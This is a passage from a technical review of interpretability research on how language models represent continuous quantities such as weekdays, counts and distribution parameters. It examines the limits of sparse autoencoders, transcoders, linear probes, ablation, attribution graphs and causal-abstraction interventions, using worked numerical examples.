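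They also intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the experiment at layer 2, where the rest of the network still has to process the change. The output then moved in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly between days.

Gupta and colleagues next looked for anything that might fill the arcs between neighbouring days. Time of day was the obvious candidate, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday, and Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift Mistral's representation of a day towards its neighbours. Clock times also caused shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction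 of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane moved it by one to two hours.

Activations for sentences that express uncertainty between two days, like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the arcs between the days either. They moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle, and hardly at all around it. Activations from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

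The circle therefore seems to hold seven labels in a meaningful order, which makes it a poor example of analog computation. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so the finding may not apply to colours or temperatures. They also caution that researchers don't fully understand why activations are less sensitive in some regions than in others.

### An estimate of a mean and a spread

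The mean of a list of random numbers is a continuous quantity that the text doesn't state. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers call this implicit estimate of the distribution the model's belief.

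They varied the mean from 300 to 700 while holding the standard deviation at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 while holding the mean at 500. In each case the activations lay along a smooth curve, and together the mean and standard deviation formed a curved surface. Plots for other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families looked similar.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and spread by adding the shift along one curve to the shift along the other, but the predictions didn't match the real activations. The surface therefore isn't the sum of two curves, and describing the mean and the spread as separate features that add up would be wrong here, even if each feature can be a curve.

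When the mean switched from 300 to 700 after a thousand numbers, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly. Its predictions also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model can't be averaging the whole list, because after a hundred new numbers that average would have reached only 336.

The researchers intervened by shifting last-layer activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predictions centred on 500 but were much too spread out. Following the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100. The widening along the straight line comes from how this model encodes its predictions, because averaging the logarithms of two normal distributions with the same spread gives another normal distribution with that spread.

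The study passes the test only for the computation next to the output. It shows that the curve controls which distribution the model predicts, but not how earlier layers estimate the mean or which neurons contribute. It also covers only a purely numerical setting.

### How much the word "manifold" promises

Most of these papers call their curves and surfaces manifolds. In mathematics, every small patch of a manifold looks like a piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, with no gaps. Researchers have only a finite set of noisy points. They usually average the points for each value and draw a smooth curve through the averages, although infinitely many other curves pass through the same averages.

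Individual activations can lie far from the average for their day of the week. In Gupta and colleagues' web text, the typical distance was 0.65 times the circle's radius, while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Subtracting the shift common to all seven days reduced the typical distance to 0.23 radii. Two-dimensional plots can also make a shape look simpler than it is. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral bend noticeably in a third dimension.

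Bhalla and colleagues use the word "manifold" for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. They acknowledge in a footnote that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and they say it is an open problem whether real activations satisfy the strict definition.

The objection is strongest for weekdays, which have no values between them. For an age, a temperature or a mean, researchers can test the curve between points by leaving out some values when they fit it, then checking whether it predicts the activations for those values. The number helix passed a test of this kind in GPT-J.

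## Tests of sparse dictionaries on continuous quantities

If the activations for ages or years lie on a curve, an SAE that reconstructs them accurately must preserve the curve, but a person may not be able to find it by looking at the dictionary features one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues therefore defined what it means for an SAE to capture a curve, then tested whether SAEs trained on a language model do so.

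### Capture, tiling, shattering and dilution

They treat an activation as a sum of points from several curves or surfaces,

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where mᵢ is a position on shape i and fᵢ places that position in activation space. Only a few shapes contribute to any one input. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

Let k be the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains a shape. A circle has k = 2, although a single angle specifies a position on it. An SAE captures the shape if one fixed group of at most k dictionary features reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. A person who found that group could then describe the whole shape, using the features' strengths as coordinates.

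The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different regions. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where roughly one feature is active in each region and a different one becomes active at the border. In dilution, several overlapping features are active at every point, and the group is much larger than k. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the main problem for interpretability, because the features are not coherently organized. The ten counting features in Haiku form a fairly orderly tiling, with about two active at once.

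### A circle rebuilt from four directions and from twelve

A circle of radius 1 shows why training might favour tiling. Dictionary features can only add non-negative amounts of their directions. With four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the point at 20° is 0.94 of the first plus 0.34 of the second. With twelve directions, 30 degrees apart, the same point is 0.35 of the direction at 0° plus 0.68 of the one at 30°. Both reconstructions are exact. If only one feature can be active, the best choice is the nearest direction, which leaves an error:

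| Directions | Active features | Largest error | Average squared error | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

When one feature is active, using twelve directions instead of four cuts the average squared error to an eighth. When two are active, four directions already reconstruct the input exactly, but using twelve reduces the total activation by a fifth. Many SAEs have a training penalty proportional to that total, so training favours more directions even when they don't improve accuracy. This incentive fades quickly, since going from twelve directions to twenty-four only lowers the total from 1.02 to 1.01.

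The example also shows that the definition of capture is slightly too strict. Two directions span the plane, but without negative coefficients they reach only about a quarter of the circle. An SAE could fix this by shifting the origin with a constant, but then both features would also be active on inputs unrelated to the circle. In practice, a compact solution for a circle needs three or four features.

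### When a dictionary can recover a curve

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under a condition on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest cosine similarity between any two of its directions, ignoring sign. Suppose a shape lies in a k-dimensional flat space, some k dictionary directions span exactly that space, and

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE reconstructs the shape with an error of at most λ, an idealised sparse decoder captures it with an error of at most a constant times λ.

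The proof works because all the other directions are nearly perpendicular to the chosen k. Any accurate sparse reconstruction of a point in the shape's space therefore gives them almost no weight.

This condition is strict. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so every pair of directions in the dictionary must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For a curve that fills six dimensions, the limit is 1/11, which requires about 85 degrees. The twelve directions in the example fail the condition because neighbours have a similarity of 0.87. The theorem therefore assumes there is no tiling, and it gives no reason to expect training to avoid it. It also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right k directions.

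The idealised decoder chooses its features by a step-by-step search, whereas a trained SAE computes each activation with a single weighted sum and a threshold. Suppose each of the twelve features on the circle has activation proportional to ReLU(cos δ − cos 30°), where δ is the angle between the input and the feature's direction. Even with the best scaling, the reconstruction is 18% too short at the twelve directions and 18% too long halfway between them, although the same directions allow a perfect reconstruction with different activations.

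### Known shapes, then a language model

Bhalla and colleagues tested what SAEs learn by training them on artificial activations with 128 dimensions, built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four of the shapes. The SAEs had 512 dictionary features, with between 3 and 25 allowed to be active at once. For each shape, the researchers kept only a few dictionary directions that best spanned it and measured how much of the shape the SAE's activations still reconstructed.

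Dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features, so each shape broke into pieces. Redundant features became active when more were allowed, and each feature became less specific. The best setting is surprisingly low, because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average, more than four features can span. In a separate analysis of which features were active together, the groups belonging to each shape were clearest with 8 to 16 active features. Choosing either setting requires knowing roughly how many shapes are present, which nobody knows for a language model.

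The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the curves compactly. As the researchers allowed more features, the share of a curve that those features explained kept rising, even when the features far outnumbered the curve's dimensions. An SAE needs a few extra features because its features can't take negative values, but that can't account for a gap this large, so dilution is a fair description.

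Individual features had smooth, overlapping tuning curves. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to every tenth year, following the last digit, and others indicated the decade. A feature that responds to 1907, 1917 and 1927 looks scattered along a timeline, but it could cover one compact region of a circle with period 10, like the circles in the number helix. So whether a feature seems local depends on which shape the researcher assumes the values lie on.

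The type of SAE also affected the division. On the weekday circle, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, divided the plane by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on total activation divided it along straight lines. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) explains that an encoder's design restricts the regions in which its features can be active, so each design works best for concepts with a particular arrangement.

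### Whether curves use up the dictionary

If finer tiling keeps reducing the loss, a larger SAE might keep subdividing common curves and never learn rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would happen. It models training as choosing how many dictionary features to assign to each concept. It assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curve with n features is proportional to n^−β.

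The trade-off is easy to calculate when only the most common concept is a curve and every other concept needs just one feature. Adding a feature to the curve lowers the loss by about βn^−(1+β), measured in units of the curve's frequency. Using it for the i-th concept lowers the loss by i^−(1+α). The two are equal when

i = (n^(1+β)/β)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and a hundred million features on the curve, i is about 2.9 million. This agrees with Michaud and colleagues' simulation, in which an SAE with a hundred million features found only three million concepts when β was much smaller than α, and almost all the other features went to the curve. When every concept is a curve and β is larger than α, the number of concepts found instead grows in proportion to the dictionary's size.

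Neither exponent is known for real models. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features are active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Tiling would distort that estimate, however. They measured β at about 0.05 for SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, which would be well inside the harmful range.

But those spheres were hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This matches the four-direction solution for the circle.

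Thresholds probably explain the difference. Suppose a feature is active when r cos δ exceeds cos 30°, where r is the distance from the centre and δ is the angle from the feature's direction. It covers 30 degrees on either side at r = 1 and 64 degrees at r = 2, and it is never active at r = 0.5. Narrow tiles therefore work at only one distance. The four-direction solution works at every distance because it needs no threshold. Activations would vary in distance from the centre if features grow stronger by scaling, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes.

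Michaud and colleagues also checked whether trained SAEs devote thousands of features to a single low-dimensional curve, in which case many features would point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope they found only small clusters of such features, between 10 and 100 features per SAE. In the SAE they examined more closely, each of these features had a nearest neighbour that was never active. An SAE for InceptionV1 had many more near-duplicates, but these may be plain copies, which its training penalty does little to discourage. They left the question open. The evidence so far suggests that SAEs use more features than necessary for curves, as in Llama, but not that these features take up most of the dictionary.

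### The error that remains

SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained, and curves are one possible reason. Anthropic proposed another in a 2024 note, which is that some features are too rare for an SAE to find. It called these features dark matter. For example, a dictionary of 13 million features included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model also had information about individual coffee shops.

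Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same term, "dark matter", for everything an SAE fails to reconstruct. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Directions the dictionary had not yet learned would produce linearly predictable error. In the middle layers, the error the map could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed.

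If that trend continues, larger dictionaries alone won't remove the nonlinear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and learned features that were slightly harder to interpret. Choosing the active features with a better search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Restoring the nonlinear part recovered about as much predictive performance as its size would suggest, so it still affects the model's predictions.

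Curves would produce nonlinear error. In the circle example with twelve directions and one active feature, a linear map could predict only about 2% of the squared error. That error shrinks rapidly as directions are added, but the nonlinear error in Gemma did not. Simple circles therefore explain it poorly, though surfaces with many dimensions, where adding directions reduces the error very slowly, could still contribute. Engels and colleagues did not test this.

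Later work has questioned whether everything in an activation should be sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies dictionary features that are active more than 10% of the time and argues that they are not just training failures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small reconstruction error is weak evidence of a correct dictionary. The paper uses artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

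### Curve pieces or imposed units

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curves explain several common complaints about SAEs. Dictionaries trained on the same data differ because a curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. Automatic explanations of features are odd because each feature covers an arbitrary stretch of the curve. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening a feature, is unreliable because it pushes activations off the curve. On the circle, adding a full unit of the 90° direction to the point at 20° gives an angle of 55° and a length of 1.64, which is off the circle.

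Alternatively, an SAE may impose its own units on the activations, whether or not they contain curves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initial weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition but not a list of the features the model uses.

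Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data support this reading, because the data contained no curves and most of the SAEs still missed most of the directions. The researchers also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). However, one restricted version was freer than "near random" suggests, because its directions could turn up to 37 degrees from where they started, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction.

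Different tilings also explain less of the instability than they first seem to. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, a threshold they took from Paulo and Belrose. Two sets of four evenly spaced directions on a circle can always be matched so that the directions in each pair are at most 45 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.707. Any two even tilings of a circle with the same number of features would therefore count as identical if that number is four or more. To explain a 70% mismatch, the tiles would have to be uneven or lie on shapes that bend through many dimensions.

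Peng and colleagues also found more stability than the usual account suggests. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the main directions of variation in the same collections overlapped by at most 15%. They derive this stability from a theory in which representations consist of one-dimensional features and SAEs find the most common ones first. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs likewise recovered mainly the most common directions.

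These results come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, not from the residual stream of a language model. The threshold also limits them, because it is generous enough that tiles on a circle would pass as persistent features.

Bhalla and colleagues' best evidence that curves make SAE features unstable is that different SAEs learned different individual features but closely matched in how they arranged the points on a given curve. However, any SAE with a small enough error has to preserve that arrangement, so the match would occur even if the features were arbitrary. A better test would train many SAEs from different starting weights and measure instability separately for features on known curves and features of discrete concepts. If curves cause the instability, it should be concentrated in the features on curves, but if it is just as common in the discrete ones,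 the training method is the more likely cause.

Researchers could also check where one feature gives way to the next. If the borders' positions on a curve differ between dictionaries and the model's output doesn't change distinctively at them, the dictionary creates the borders. On the weekday circle, the output changes in steps between days, so a dictionary with one feature per day would follow a division that the model itself makes. Haiku's character count is harder to classify because dictionaries of three sizes divided it similarly, which could reflect real units or a bias of the training method they share.

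The biggest difference between the two readings is how far to trust the dictionary features that don't lie on curves. The artificial data without curves show that curves can't be the whole explanation.

### Transcoders and the missing nonlinear step

Even a perfect SAE describes activations at only one point in the network. In the modular addition networks, the MLP layer turns half the angle of a + b into the whole angle. One SAE could describe the layer's input and another its output, but neither would describe the doubling, which happens in the neurons' activation functions.

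A transcoder addresses this by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input through a large set of sparse features. Each feature has input weights, an activation function and an output direction, so features can replace neurons in an account of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

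But a transcoder can produce the right output by a different method from the original layer's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate using two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same neurons. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this input and produced the whole output. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it uses one active feature instead of three, although the original layer processes the input like any other.

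The two methods respond differently to small changes. Slightly lowering the first coordinate of the repeated input changes only the first output in the original layer, but the memorising feature changes all three. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which list how much each output changes with each input. The penalty removed the memorising feature, though some remaining features shifted slightly from the correct ones. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small, irrelevant effects to the Jacobian.

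Olah treats approximating a curve with many discrete features as a problem of simplicity, like the "complexity tax" in the Haiku study, and not of faithfulness. That seems right for describing a curve, but less so for computing with one. Suppose a transcoder imitates the angle-doubling layer with twelve narrow features. For inputs at distance 1 from the origin, each feature is active within 30 degrees of its own input direction and writes the doubled angle, and the transcoder can match the correct output to within about 13%. If the input doubles in size, the output of the original ReLU neurons also doubles, because they have no thresholds in this example. For an input along one of the twelve directions, the transcoder's output instead grows about fourteenfold, because the activation of the matching feature rises sharply and neighbouring features become active too.

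The transcoder has replaced a sum of many broad contributions with something closer to a lookup table. Tests on ordinary text might not reveal the difference if larger inputs are rare, but checking the Jacobian or rescaling the inputs would reveal it.

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can't depart very far from the model's computation, because it has to reproduce the true activations after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders, such as the one in *Circuit Tracing*, have more freedom because one feature can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a small network that computes logical functions in known steps, the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produce the same behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup-table features for addition also come from a cross-layer transcoder,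 so they may misrepresent the model's computation in the same way. The interventions on these features don't establish that the original neurons use a table.

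## Tests of probes, ablation and attribution

Probes, ablation and attribution can work directly on a network's neurons, without a learned dictionary that might misrepresent the computation. But each can give misleading results when a quantity is spread over many neurons.

### What a straight-line probe misses

Suppose a network stores an angle θ between −90° and 90° as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a semicircle. If all angles are equally common, the best linear probe estimates θ as 1.27 sin θ, in radians, with an R² of 0.986. This is about the same as the 0.985 for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A network that stored the angle along a straight line with a little noise could give the same R².

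The curve shows in the probe's errors, which follow a pattern that random noise would not produce. The predictions are 17 degrees too close to zero at either end of the semicircle and up to 7 degrees too far from zero in between. The probe also fails when the angles cover the whole circle, where R² drops to 0.61.

A probe can predict a quantity perfectly from a copy that the network doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes a number x and has three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. A probe on the first unit predicts x perfectly, although that unit has no effect on the output.

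### Regression capacity

Slatton and colleagues developed a theory of how easily a linear readout can recover a continuous quantity. They consider P values of the quantity and N neurons. The responses to each value form a cloud instead of a single point, because other things vary too, such as the background behind an object. A readout with weights w works if

|w·x − y| ≤ ε

for every response x in every cloud, where y is the cloud's value and ε is the largest error allowed. The regression capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which such a readout exists. For recorded data, N is the smallest number of random dimensions onto which one can project the responses and still have at least an even chance that a readout exists.

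The theory predicts that capacity falls when the clouds get wider or extend in more dimensions, and rises when larger errors are allowed. If each cloud is a single random point and no error is allowed, the capacity is exactly 1. A thousand neurons can then match any thousand labels, even meaningless ones, so a probe's accuracy on its own training data may be worthless as evidence. Allowing errors as large as the labels' standard deviation raises the capacity to about 1.85.

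These formulas assume that every pair of clouds is equally correlated. That isn't true of a curve, because neighbouring values have similar activations. The version for recorded data doesn't need this assumption. Slatton and colleagues applied it to recordings from macaques that viewed objects of different sizes and in different positions. Capacity rose from the raw pixels to a middle visual area and again to a later one. In a language model, the measure would estimate how many neurons a later layer would need in order to read a quantity, but it wouldn't show whether that layer reads it.

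### Redundancy and compensation

Ablating one neuron may have only a small effect because the neuron is one of many equal contributors, as with the population vector, and later layers may partly compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation for single attention heads. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found such self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes replacing a head's output raised the score.

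Some of this needs no backup mechanism. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, which magnifies everything that remains. If the correct token's score was 15 and the remaining vector grows by 2%, the score changes by

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

so this effect alone would explain the example. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone.

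Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons per model that carried a little over half of the preference for the correct verdict. They set these neurons to several values on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. For 68 of 81 later units, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with λ, and for 52 of those 68 it fell as λ rose.

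For example, a unit that contributes 1 − 3λ normally (at λ = 1) contributes −2, which counts against the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. An ordinary ablation tests only one value of λ, so this unit would look like a backup that had switched on, although it responds to the signal in the same way at every value of λ.

If compensation is proportional in this way, it hides the same fraction of the effect whether an experimenter removes one neuron or a hundred. The result may not hold for a population code, because Ahmad and colleagues studied a yes-or-no judgement that depended heavily on one or two neurons. They also chose the later units for their readable connections to words for truth and falsity.

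### Removing a subspace instead of a neuron

Redundancy is less of a problem when the experimenter removes directions in activation space rather than individual neurons. In a population of a hundred cosine neurons, each activation is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, so the activation vector is always cos θ times one fixed vector plus sin θ times another. Removing the directions of those two vectors sets every activation to zero and leaves no information about θ, whereas removing two neurons leaves 98 that still determine θ exactly.

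But the experimenter has to find all the relevant directions. In the semicircle example, removing the probe's direction would delete sin θ but leave cos θ, which still determines how far the angle is from zero.

### Interventions that create a variable

Replacing part of an activation can also mislead. Suppose an experimenter gives Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network an input of 1 and wants to produce the output for an input of 5. The experimenter copies the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5. This changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

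The direction therefore seems to store x, even though the first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero in normal use. The two inputs differed in the first unit, and the intervention moved that difference into the second unit, which does affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should predict "Mary", and to do this it represents whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that replacing the activation along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction on the neurons of MLP layer 8 and another on the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the difference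 between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

| Part replaced | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results roughly agree. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a component that the output weights map to zero. The layer has many such components because it has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions. Population codes also have many. If a hundred neurons write only an angle's two coordinates, 98 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the output.

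Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a faithful direction can fail the same test. The third unit of the small network carries x to the output, but if one removes the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero, the intervention that should change the output from 1 to 5 changes it only to 1.8. They also note that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they treat as a failure to find anything.

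The first objection shows that splitting a direction into two parts isn't a reliable test by itself. But it doesn't explain why replacing the whole MLP layer failed, and that failure is stronger evidence that the layer doesn't carry the information. On the second objection, Makelov and colleagues had already argued that almost halving the model's preference is a large effect for one component, since several components often carry the same signal.

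In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the results depended heavily on which units they tested. No direction within a single attention head of layer 8 could change the answer, so testing the heads one at a time would have missed the information. A direction that covered the two most important heads worked in less than 20% of cases, and one that covered the layer's whole attention output worked in about 48%.

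Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing single coordinates can push activations outside their normal range, which is another risk of intervening on a curve. For example, on a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of the point at 0° with the second coordinate of the point at 90° gives (1, 1), which is 41% too far from the centre. An experimenter who wants to change an angle should therefore replace both coordinates together.

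Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in three common methods, including reconstruction with an SAE. They consider a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal use. A departure can also have effects that appear only on inputs the experimenter didn't test.

### When an attribution graph leaves out everything

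Suppose 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.1% of an effect, and an attribution graph keeps only neurons that contribute more than 1%. The graph would be empty, although the neurons together produce the whole effect.

The graph is more misleading when a few neurons exceed the threshold and many fall below it. If ten neurons supply 3% each and 700 others supply 0.1% each, the graph shows only the ten and omits 70% of the effect. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest neurons instead doesn't solve the problem, because the choice among equal contributors is arbitrary. Researchers should at least report the total effect that the graph omits. If they already suspect that certain neurons form a group, such as those with the same frequency in a modular addition network, they can apply the threshold to the group's total.

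Adding up contributions is only valid if the attributions really sum to the effect. The simplest attribution multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Let each of the 1,000 neurons have an activation of 0.001, so that their sum S is 1, and let the output depend on S in one of four ways:

| Output | Value | Sum of attributions | Change when one neuron is removed |
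|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | −0.001 |
| S² | 1 | 2 | −0.002 |
| ReLU(S − 0.9) | 0.1 | 1 | −0.001 |
| The smaller of S and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions add up to the output only in the first row, where the output is proportional to S. They add up to twice the output with the square and ten times the output with the threshold. In the last row, the output has reached its ceiling, so every neuron gets an attribution of zero, even though removing all of them would reduce the output to zero.

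Integrated gradients corrects the totals by raising all the activations from zero together and averaging the gradient along the way. In the last row, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attributions add up to 0.5. But raising only one neuron from zero, with the other 999 held at their final values, still gives that neuron an attribution of zero, because the sum never drops below the ceiling. Arora and colleagues note that researchers use several versions of the method for neurons inside a network, and that these do not necessarily satisfy the conditions that guarantee a correct total.

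Arora and colleagues used RelP, a method that needs less compute and treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers. Attention weights, for example, are fixed at their values on the current prompt. In Llama's MLP layers, two linear functions of the input still multiply each other, which would double the attributions as in the S² row, so RelP halves the gradient there. The attributions then add up to the right total, but they don't predict the effect of removing a neuron. In the last row of the table, a fixed multiplier of 0.5 would give every neuron an attribution of 0.0005, although removing any one of them changes nothing.

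### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues used these attributions to test the belief that circuits made of neurons are too large to be useful. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations.

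About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. SAE features for the MLP outputs needed circuits of about the same size. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector instead of neurons. Circuits made of those coordinates were about a hundred times larger.

Arora and colleagues kept neurons with at least 0.5% of the total attribution for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. Changing the activation of one neuron related to state capitals switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of their 50 questions.

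Of the tasks that Arora and colleagues studied, agreement, capitals and antonyms are discrete, and only addition is close to continuous. Using 10,000 sums, they found neurons for each last digit whose attributions distinguished sums ending in that digit from the others with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1, which is equally informative. The patterns for the tens digit were noisier, and the researchers suggest that those neurons may track the approximate size of the sum.

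This doesn't establish whether the last-digit neurons act as rules or as waves, and neither does Nikankin and colleagues' matching of neurons to rules. Arora and colleagues also didn't measure how many neurons a complete addition circuit needs.

Other studies suggest that a 0.5% threshold would work for some continuous computations and fail for others. If neurons contributed equally, each of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama's addition module would supply 3.6% of the total. Each of the 433 in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network would supply 0.23%, and each of the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues needed for one arithmetic operation would supply 0.03%.

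### Aligning an algorithm with a subspace

Causal abstraction uses interventions to test an explicit hypothesis about the whole computation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory, in which a variable in a simple algorithm can correspond to a linear subspace spread over many neurons.

Distributed alignment search can test the hypothesis that a model computes a sum s and then outputs it. The method learns a rotation of the activations and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to s. The experimenter runs the model on 36 + 59 and on 12 + 30, then copies those coordinates from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should now output 42 instead of 95. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

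The procedure also works for continuous variables, but the subspace needs enough dimensions to contain the whole shape that represents the variable. An angle needs two, and the character count in Haiku needed about six. The size of the error is more informative than accuracy, because accuracy treats all wrong answers the same, however close they are to the correct value.

The restriction to rotations is important. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the alignment can be any reversible function of the activations, then any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it. The possible inputs must also be countable, and the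 algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers.

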